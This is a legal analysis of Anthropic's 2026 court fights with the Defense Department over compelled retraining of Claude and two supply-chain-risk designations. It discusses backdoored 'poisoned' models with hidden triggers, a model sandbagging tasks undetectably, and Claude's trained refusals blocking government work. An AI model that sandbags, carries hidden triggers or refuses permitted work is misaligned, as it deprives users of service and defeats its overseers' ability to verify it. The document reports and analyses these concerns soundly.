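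Rozenshtein considers the Apple cases the closest analogy to forced retraining, but he thinks the government would have a stronger case against Anthropic. The All Writs Act helps courts carry out powers they already have, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. Orenstein's reasoning in the New York case also depended on a long record of Congress considering the power in question, and there is no comparable record on retraining AI models. The Defense Production Act also does not tell courts to weigh how offensive an order is to the company. Anthropic could still cite the New York ruling as an example of a judge refusing to read old, general words as permission to conscript a software company.

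### Is a model's training a form of speech?

American courts agree that some computer code is speech, but they disagree about how much. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that code conveying information is speech but that its "functional capability" is not. On 12 February 2026, twelve days before Hegseth's ultimatum, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use." The case concerned files that let a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), which lost the case, asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve what they call an acknowledged split among the appeals courts.

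Anthropic's supporters focus on the choices behind the sentences a model produces rather than on its weights, which look functional because nobody reads them for their content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued in its *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as design choices. Elsewhere, EFF has written that forcing a company to rewrite its code to remove guardrails "means compelling different expression".

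This has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court recognized that social media companies can be expressing themselves when they decide which posts to show. *Does the First Amendment Protect Anthropic from Hegseth*, a post on an effective altruism forum, suggests that Anthropic could make the same argument about its safeguards. But several justices doubted how far the principle extends. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human is still making an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to an AI model. Anthropic could fairly answer that people wrote the constitution it uses to train Claude.

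Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases a different argument on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, a designer who believed marriage is between a man and a woman wanted to sell custom wedding websites but feared Colorado's anti-discrimination law would require her to make them for gay couples. The Supreme Court held that the state could not force her to create an expressive work with a message she rejected. The designer's argument depended on the sites being custom work, not prepackaged products.

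Applied to AI, that distinction makes access to the ordinary Claude resemble the prepackaged product, and a Claude retrained on the military's instructions resemble the custom one. The argument would therefore help Anthropic resist retraining, but it would do little to save the two red lines, because Anthropic would not have to create anything to delete two contract terms. As the piece's title indicates, Anthropic did not make this argument in its lawsuit. It alleged retaliation for what it had said instead.

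One reply is that a tool built to order expresses nothing. A wedding website carries a message to the guests, but a model that sorts radar signals carries none, and a model that summarizes intercepted communications for military analysts produces those summaries for the government that ordered it. The analysts would know that the department had demanded the changes, so they would have no reason to take the model's behavior as Anthropic's opinion.

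This reply is convincing for a weapon but less so for a general-purpose model that answers questions in prose. If the government ordered Anthropic to train Claude to argue that mass surveillance of Americans is harmless, it would be very close to making the company write propaganda. An order that Claude complete a lawful surveillance task when told to would be much easier to describe as a rule about function. Government lawyers would presumably draft the order that way and would probably then win on the speech question, though the law is unsettled enough that Anthropic would have a serious case.

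Even if a court found that the order compelled speech, the government could try to show that it was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. National security would easily count as a compelling interest. Narrow tailoring would be harder to show, because Anthropic could ask why the department had not bought a model from a willing competitor.

### Resignations, verification and damage to the model

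A company that lost all these arguments would still need people to do the work. Apple told the court that the government wanted to conscript people to write code in a secure facility for several weeks, on a mission contrary to their values. It compared the order to forcing someone to perform a contract for personal services, which courts have long refused to do. They have been especially reluctant when the work requires, in the words of an 1870 Supreme Court decision, "skill, personal labor, and cultivated judgment." That March, The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers were talking about refusing the work or resigning.

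A rated order would bind Anthropic but not its engineers, who could still resign. Few people know how to train a leading AI model, and those who do can easily find other jobs. If enough of them quit, the company could truthfully tell the government that it could not deliver. But Anthropic's staff had already built a version of Claude for national security work, and some would probably stay because they thought someone less careful would otherwise do the job.

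The government could try to do the work itself, using the company's files. An Apple engineer said under oath in 2016 that officials would not know enough about Apple's software to do this, even with the source code. That may have been true, but the FBI soon got into the phone in that case without Apple's help. A court would have reason to doubt an AI developer that claimed nobody else could modify its model.

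An order to retrain would also be difficult to enforce. Apple's software had three listed functions, and the FBI could have checked each of them by trying it on the phone. Compliance with an order that a model must "support all lawful military uses" would be much harder to check, since nobody can test every use in advance. A model might accept every task and still do some of them badly, and officials could not easily tell whether Anthropic was holding back, had tried and failed, or had reached an ordinary limit of the technology. Courts generally punish a company for contempt only if it has violated a clear order, and Anthropic's lawyers could argue that a vague standard of performance was unclear or that the company had met it.

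Retraining might also make the model worse. Lee and colleagues write that removing trained safeguards produces a fundamentally different system, whose behavior is unpredictable where mistakes are most serious, such as in choosing targets. They are lawyers and cite no experiment for this claim, so it is best treated as a warning. They also describe Claude Gov as a version that Anthropic had fine-tuned to have fewer restrictions, and Hegseth praised the capabilities of the model his department was using. A developer can evidently relax some limits without ruining a model. But Anthropic chose those changes and had time to test them, which might not be true of changes made under a government deadline.

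### Why the government chose exclusion instead

By Friday 27 February, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat to use the Act in favor of a more dramatic step, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. No official explanation for the change has come to light.

Timing may have been one reason the department did not use the act. Anthropic would normally have had at least 10 working days to answer a rated order, and could have used that time to prepare a lawsuit over powers that no court had tested in this way. The department could also turn to other AI companies by then. Rozenshtein reports that xAI had agreed to the department's terms for classified work and that other leading companies had accepted them for unclassified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth ordered the designation.

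The threat also risked losing votes that the administration needed to renew the Act, which was due to expire in September. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose committee handles the renewal, and Senator Andy Kim had warned that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. A letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026) on 27 February called the threats "a chilling abuse of government power." It is unclear whether any of this influenced Hegseth, who was about to take a different step that the same critics disliked just as much.

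Hegseth may never have intended to issue an order. Rozenshtein observed before the deadline that Hegseth did not need to win in court; he only needed a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Baker makes the same point about the Act in general, writing that officials can sometimes get what they want because a company knows the power might exist. Even a weak legal case can be useful as a threat, since the company bears the risk of being wrong. The threat against Anthropic failed, and the administration had to choose between litigating it and moving on.

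### An essential supplier or a dangerous one?

Like Amodei, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found Hegseth's two threats contradictory, calling them "inherently opposing positions". Rozenshtein also found them difficult to reconcile.

But a government can need a supplier that it does not trust. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States no longer wanted to depend on the Russian engines in the rockets that launched its military satellites, but it could not immediately replace them. Congress restricted further purchases but let the Air Force keep buying a limited number of engines while American companies developed an alternative. The same logic applies to the six-month period in which Anthropic was supposed to keep serving the department while the department looked for a replacement.

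Carrying out either of Hegseth's threats required an official determination. A compulsory order required the president or his delegate to deem Claude necessary or appropriate for the national defense, and a designation required Hegseth to find that Anthropic posed a risk. The threats themselves arguably did not contradict each other, because threats are not factual claims. But if the government had carried out both, Anthropic's lawyers would have cited each finding to challenge the other.

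How serious the contradiction is depends on what the department feared. If it feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude at a bad moment, then ordering the company to keep supplying it was a reasonable response, and finding another supplier was a reasonable next step. Michael and Hegseth mostly described this fear in public, when they complained about a company with a veto. If the department instead believed that Anthropic might secretly tamper with its model, threatening to compel the company to keep supplying Claude made no sense, and having the same company retrain it would have been reckless.

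## The first supply-chain-risk designation and why a court struck it down

Hegseth based the first designation on Section 3252, a law about secret tampering. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed military networks to attack through their own suppliers. A hostile government might, for example, get malicious code into a component before anyone installed it in a weapon.

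Agencies normally must follow set procedures before barring a contractor. Section 3252 lets the secretary of defense bypass them and sometimes limit what he discloses about the decision. In exchange, Congress defined the risk narrowly and required several steps before the secretary could exclude anyone. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on both the narrow definition and the required steps when she struck down the designation in August 2026.

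### What Section 3252 allows

Under the statute, a supply chain risk exists when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or to disrupt or degrade its use. The tampering can happen at any stage from design to maintenance. The Defense Department's 2012 instructions for applying the law described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." "Other hostile elements" could include an American company, but as of September 2026 Anthropic was the only American company ever designated, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

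Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

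The exclusion applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or inside weapons. It can also cover technology that a contractor buys for such a system, but not equipment the contractor acquires incidentally. An engineering firm could therefore keep using an excluded company's software for its payroll.

Trump and Hegseth announced something much larger on 27 February.

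| Measure | What it cut off | Authority in Section 3252 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency's use of Anthropic's technology | None |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | All commercial dealings between Anthropic and the military's contractors, suppliers and partners | None |
| Formal designation, 3 March | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems, whether it sold them directly or as a subcontractor | Yes, if the secretary met the definition and followed the steps |

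Under Hegseth's post, a company that sold boots to the Army would have had to cancel its office subscriptions to Claude. Taken literally, the ban would also have stopped Amazon and Google, which sell cloud computing to the military, from renting servers to Anthropic.

Civilian agencies began complying with Trump's post the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The Energy Department's nuclear security agency later sent Anthropic stop-work orders. On 5 March the Defense Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and networks, a wider category than the national security systems that Section 3252 covers.

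### The injunction of March 2026

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. It told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. If the measures stood, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

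Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which stopped the government from enforcing the measures while the case continued. She had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quoted her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she also said that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", and called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the department, called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

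The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) covered both posts and the formal designation. Plaintiffs usually have to provide a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, and Lin set Anthropic's at $100. The order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers.

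Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court for an emergency stay. The government filed a notice of appeal on 2 April (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026) but never asked for the stay. This later hurt its case, because it had complied with the injunction for five months and could not point to any resulting harm.

### What the government had to show for its fears

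In late July Lin held a hearing on whether to decide the case by summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. According to Parloff (2026), both sides in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* agreed that the case was ready for a final decision. Lin issued her decision on 27 August.

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. Hegseth had ordered the designation the previous Friday, so the analysis came one business day after the decision it was supposed to support. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

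Anthropic answered with sworn statements from two of its executives, and the government offered no evidence against them. Anthropic's role on the department's systems ends when it hands over the model. It cannot see what users type, and it cannot access, change or switch off a deployed model. A deployed model also does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot send it a small update and must instead train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

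The government's position changed as this became clear. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second sworn statement discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that it feared Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" replacement.

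This second fear is more plausible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained models to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appeared, and that standard safety training had failed to remove the behavior. Ordinary testing might not find something a developer had deliberately hidden in a model. But the department gave the court no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The danger of a poisoned model therefore justified caution with every AI supplier, and the department needed a further reason to single out Anthropic.

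Other evidence suggested that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin found it difficult to reconcile the email with the memorandum. Officials may have been using the designation to get a better deal, but Section 3252 does not allow that either.

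In April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. The company had briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it to anyone outside, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. News reports at about the same time described the National Security Agency and NASA deploying the model. The government submitted nothing to explain why it would want help from a company it considered an adversary.

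The Mythos evidence is weaker than the email because all of it postdates the designation. Officials could have changed their minds in April, or decided that the model was worth the risk. But the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so the government could not easily attribute the interest in Mythos to civilian agencies with a different view.

### Retaliation for speech

The government may not punish a person for criticizing it, even with a measure it could lawfully take for another reason. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

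Government lawyers argued that the case involved a contract dispute, not speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Amodei had been publicly debating how a government should use AI, and that speech on such an important subject stays protected even when the subject also comes up in negotiations. She cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public union's bargaining over pay and benefits as a matter of great public concern. The government did not dispute that measures like these would discourage people from speaking.

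The main disagreement was about the department's motive. Anthropic had angered the department by refusing its terms and by criticizing them publicly, and only the criticism was clearly protected speech. The government said it would have assessed the same risk if the company had refused without speaking publicly.

Lin relied heavily on timing, since Hegseth and Trump acted the day after Amodei's public statement. That is not very strong evidence by itself, because that day was also the deadline Hegseth had set on 24 February. The timing fits punishment for refusing just as well as punishment for the statement. Lin also noted that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, although the same two limits had applied throughout the department's use of Claude. But the department had not demanded their removal for most of that period, so this evidence is also inconclusive.

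The government's own words are much stronger evidence. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own public relations and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He listed this conduct among the reasons the risk had grown. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". An official worried only about contract terms would have little reason to include any of this in a risk assessment.

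The government argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought that Michael had been quietly working toward a contract while Hegseth and Trump made a public example of the company. She accepted that the department might well have signed a deal with the company after making an example of it.

The parties also disputed which legal test applied. When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more freedom and weigh its need to run its operations against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test, which comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), did not apply because Hegseth had done more than end a contract, as any customer can. He had also told private companies not to deal with each other, which only a government can do. She added that the measures would have failed the lenient test too,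 because they went far beyond what was needed to protect military systems from a poisoned model.

Hostile remarks by officials do not always invalidate a measure. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the government in a case brought by a federal employees' union. The remarks in that case were in talking points that accompanied an executive order, and the appeals court concluded that the president would have issued the order without them. Lin distinguished the two cases because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostility in the directives themselves. A more disciplined administration might therefore exclude a company for the same private reasons and leave much less evidence.

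### No chance to respond

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair process before it deprives someone of liberty or property. Damage to a person's reputation does not trigger this requirement unless the person also loses a legal right. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and forbade anyone to sell them alcohol.

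Lin relied on a ruling that the appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier. That court held that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the Defense Department listed it as a Chinese military company. Anthropic was in a similar position. The government had labeled it an adversary and also taken away its right to compete for federal work.

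Anthropic knew that the department disliked its contract terms, but it did not learn the factual basis for the designation until after it had sued. The letter of 4 March gave it 30 days to ask for reconsideration, but only after the designation had taken effect. Courts sometimes accept a hearing held after the government acts if the matter is urgent, for instance when a suspected terrorist group could move its money. The government showed no such urgency here, and Hegseth himself had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

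The government also did not show that secrecy had prevented it from giving notice, and it filed the whole record on the court's public docket. An earlier exchange would probably have helped, because Anthropic could have explained in a few pages that it had no way to access a deployed model.

### Outside the statute

The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government admitted that no statute authorized it. Its lawyers argued that the court should ignore the ban, since Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order he had no power to give. Lin replied that Hegseth had written "effective immediately" and had never withdrawn the order. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer had also refused to agree to an injunction against it. The department could have enforced the ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that kept working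 with Anthropic. Several law firms had already advised contractors to reconsider doing so.

The harder question about the designation was what Congress meant by a supply chain risk. Michael had written that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition. Lin held that the definition covers hidden acts such as sabotage and malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them over months of cordial negotiation. Many technology suppliers could slip something harmful into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it would not accept the department's terms. If that made a company a potential adversary, the secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult.

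Government lawyers also argued that the department needed the designation because it could not otherwise keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. This argument was reasonable but came too late, and Lin rejected it partly because Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. She also pointed to an ordinary purchasing rule that stops contractors from giving large subcontracts to barred companies. That rule would have helped the department less than she suggested, because it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products and would have required the department to bar Anthropic first.

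Hegseth had also skipped some required steps, and government lawyers conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless. He had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The statute requires the department to discuss the alternatives when it notifies congressional committees, but his six identical letters to them did not. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that a reorganization had given his office the job, but the department had never amended the regulation.

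Lin did not consider these errors harmless. A court can overlook an error only if it clearly made no difference, and she could not assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision with better information.

Finally, Lin held that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that the agency had not reasoned through its decision or had explained it with a pretext. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had allowed an agency head to reconsider a policy after announcing a preference, but that agency had spent six weeks on it, while Hegseth's department took two business days. Lin concluded from the changing explanations and the lack of any earlier concern about Anthropic that officials had written the justification to fit a decision already made. She also treated Michael's email as evidence of pretext but wrote that she would have reached the same result without it.

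### Trust and deference

The government could make its best argument without proving that Anthropic had done anything wrong. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so a military that uses one has to trust the people who trained it. Government lawyers feared that Anthropic could secretly change a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. A company that describes certain uses as contrary to its deepest values has at least a conceivable motive to make such a change. Soldiers would suffer if the department trusted the wrong supplier, and the department should not have to wait for sabotage before responding.

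Courts usually defer to such predictions because judges lack the military's expertise and responsibility. The government argued that the court should be especially deferential here. Lin accepted that she should defer to the department on national security, but she found no facts from which it could have predicted sabotage. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticizing the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no. She took this as a sign of what an argument based only on trust could be used to justify.

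The department's loss of trust in Anthropic would have been a good reason to stop buying from the company. It was a much weaker reason to call the company an adversary, and it could not justify telling the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude.

The America First Policy Institute criticized the ruling the next day. Its spokesman, Joel Thayer, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." He agreed with her that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review" and accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business.

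That uncertainty is real, and a commander may not care whether sabotage or a license makes a system unavailable. But Section 3252 deals with an adversary who subverts a system, whereas a supplier that states its conditions before the sale lets the department refuse them. Thayer's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to replace Anthropic, or to ask Congress for a broader law, than as an interpretation of Section 3252.

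### The judgment and the government's appeal

Lin ruled for the government on Anthropic's claim, based on the steel seizure case of 1952, that Trump's order to the agencies violated the separation of powers. Under later Supreme Court decisions, a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had mentioned the purchasing statutes only in passing. She ruled against the order on other grounds, because it was retaliatory and came without notice, but did not decide that a president can never tell agencies to stop buying from a company.

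Some agencies also won in part. Anthropic claimed that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority when they followed Trump's order. This claim succeeded against nine agencies, including the Defense, Treasury, State and Energy departments. It failed against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because there was too little evidence that they had made a final decision. Four more bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim because they had done nothing to carry out the order.

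According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Lin declared the measures unlawful and cancelled the designation, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the agencies' actions. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The government had asked her to leave the designation in force while the department corrected its mistakes, as the appeals court had done with Hesai's listing. Lin refused because Hesai had shown only procedural errors, whereas Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition.

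In April, the Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal against the March injunction. MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported that the court did so because a related case in Washington might narrow the issues. The appeal was still open in October, but it concerns only the temporary order. To undo the August ruling, the government would have to challenge the final judgment.

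The court's decision did not entitle Anthropic to the department's business, and the department was replacing Claude even while the injunction was in force. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and planned to use several suppliers.

Contractors did not get a clear answer from the case either. Even after Lin ruled for Anthropic, Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and the defense industry, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's rulings covered only the designation under Section 3252, and the one under Section 4713 was still in force.

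## The second designation and why an appeals court upheld it

Hegseth signed two designations on 3 March 2026, and Lin had jurisdiction over only one. Hegseth based the other on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). That law defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law behind the first designation, and a company can challenge its use only in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, a panel of that court upheld the designation two to one.

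### What changes under Section 4713

Section 4713 repeats much of Section 3252's definition, so the differences are easy to see.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the product | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
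| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" its use |
| Products covered | National security systems | Information technology generally |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Section 4713 does not use the word "adversary," which had been a serious problem for the government in San Francisco because Anthropic was an American company that had argued openly with its customer. The section also uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert." This change may matter even more, because a person can manipulate a system without bad intent, as a pilot does with an aircraft's controls.

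As under Section 3252, the head of the agency must still find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the agency must also normally notify the supplier first and let it respond. But the agency head may "temporarily delay" the notice after finding that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The supplier then gets notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after the agency has dealt with the urgent problem.

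Hegseth used this exception. Anthropic received his letter on 4 March but did not get the supporting material until 19 March, ten days after it sued. It then sent a response, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider.

The law gives a supplier 60 days to file a petition in the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from reviewing the action. This is why Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. No trial judge considered the facts first in the Washington case, and three appeals judges worked mainly from the department's record and the parties' written arguments.

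An exclusion under Section 4713 covers the agency's contracts with the supplier and any subcontract in which the supplier helps perform the agency's work. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. For example, an aircraft maker could no longer use Claude to write software for a fighter jet, but could still use it to write software for an airliner. Hegseth's determination did not bind civilian agencies, though the head of any civilian agency could make a similar one.

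### The refusal of a stay in April

On 11 March Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the designation until the case was over. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, thirteen days after Lin granted an injunction against the other designation. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the department obtained vital AI technology during an active military conflict.

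Anthropic had told the judges that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. But much of the feared loss came from Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company, and Lin had already blocked that order. The business still at risk in Washington was mostly defense work, so the potential harm was more contained than Anthropic's estimate suggests.

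The judges' description of the harm to the government is easier to question. Under a stay, the department would not have had to use Claude and could have switched suppliers the next day. But contractors could have kept building Claude into systems they were selling to the department, and an official who distrusted Anthropic would have wanted to stop that during a war.

The order did not decide whether the designation was lawful, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". President Trump appointed both judges. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

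### How the majority found a covered risk

Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. He began with the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which include general principles as well as blocks on specific tasks. He quoted Amodei's statement that training in "high-level principles and values" gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". General principles may lead a model to refuse a task that nobody listed as blocked, which makes them harder for a customer to plan around than a list of blocked tasks.

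He then cited times when these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, recounts that an Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Anthropic put news reports into the record that identified the contractor as Palantir, a defense software company, and the operation as the January raid that captured Maduro. Emil Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but Katsas concluded that the dispute had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended."

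The majority then applied the statute to these facts using dictionary meanings, which CCIA, a technology trade association, sets out in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). To "manipulate" is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to "deny" is "to decline to grant or allow". Under those meanings, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains a restriction into the model, and it denies the department a function when the model refuses a task. Katsas did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

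Anthropic argued that it had no back door into a deployed model and no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the department would need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

The remaining question was whether the department could have taken a less intrusive measure, such as keeping Claude out of weapons and intelligence systems but letting contractors use it for routine programming. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use by every prime contractor. This reason is sensible, but it would justify the broadest exclusion for almost any widely used software. Lin had found no evidence in the record that anyone at the department had considered an alternative.

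This reasoning is incomplete, because the trained restrictions cannot by themselves explain why Hegseth excluded the company in March. His ultimatum concerned the contract, and the two red lines existed only there. If Amodei had signed, the department would have kept using a model with the same training, including whatever made it refuse tasks.

A defender of the ruling could answer that Anthropic's refusal was evidence about later versions, because a company that insists on a limit in its contract might train that limit into its next model, where changing the contract would not remove it. This worry is reasonable, and it is probably the best way to connect the refused contract term to the statute. But it is a prediction, and Lin had looked for facts to support a similar prediction and found none. The D.C. Circuit judges were more willing to accept it because they gave the department "more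 deference" on national security.

### Late notice and protected speech

Anthropic also argued that no emergency justified skipping advance notice. The majority decided that any mistake was harmless. By September the company had seen the department's reasons and "already mounted a failed challenge", so it could not show that an earlier one would have helped.

This makes some practical sense, since sending the case back would have meant asking Hegseth the same question again. But the rule gives agencies little reason to notify suppliers in advance. An agency could exclude a supplier, hear and reject its objections afterward, and then cite the rejection as proof that earlier notice would have made no difference. People are also easier to persuade before they announce a decision than after they have defended it in public for three months.

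Anthropic's due process claim failed for a related reason. The majority held that the need to act quickly allowed the department to hear from Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before. Lin had found no such urgency, partly because Hegseth had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The department could coherently argue that the urgent problem was contractors building Claude into new systems, and that removing it from existing ones would take time anyway. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Hegseth had invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence".

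The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found no link between that advocacy and the exclusion. Katsas wrote that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

The timing is consistent with this, since the exclusion followed a deadline for accepting the term. However, the majority defined the protected speech as support for regulation, while what had most obviously annoyed officials was Anthropic's comments on the dispute itself. Michael's memorandum complained about the company's hostility "through the press", and Hegseth had publicly attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism" (a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to some of Anthropic's founders).

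### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson's dissent dealt only with what Section 4713 means. She would have held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk.

Henderson's main argument was that a general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it. A park sign that bans "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably doesn't ban prams. In Section 4713, the words "otherwise manipulate" come after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read them to cover only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." In her view, the law's history also showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". She wrote that Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

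She also objected to the broader reading's effect on other suppliers. Under the majority's definition, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

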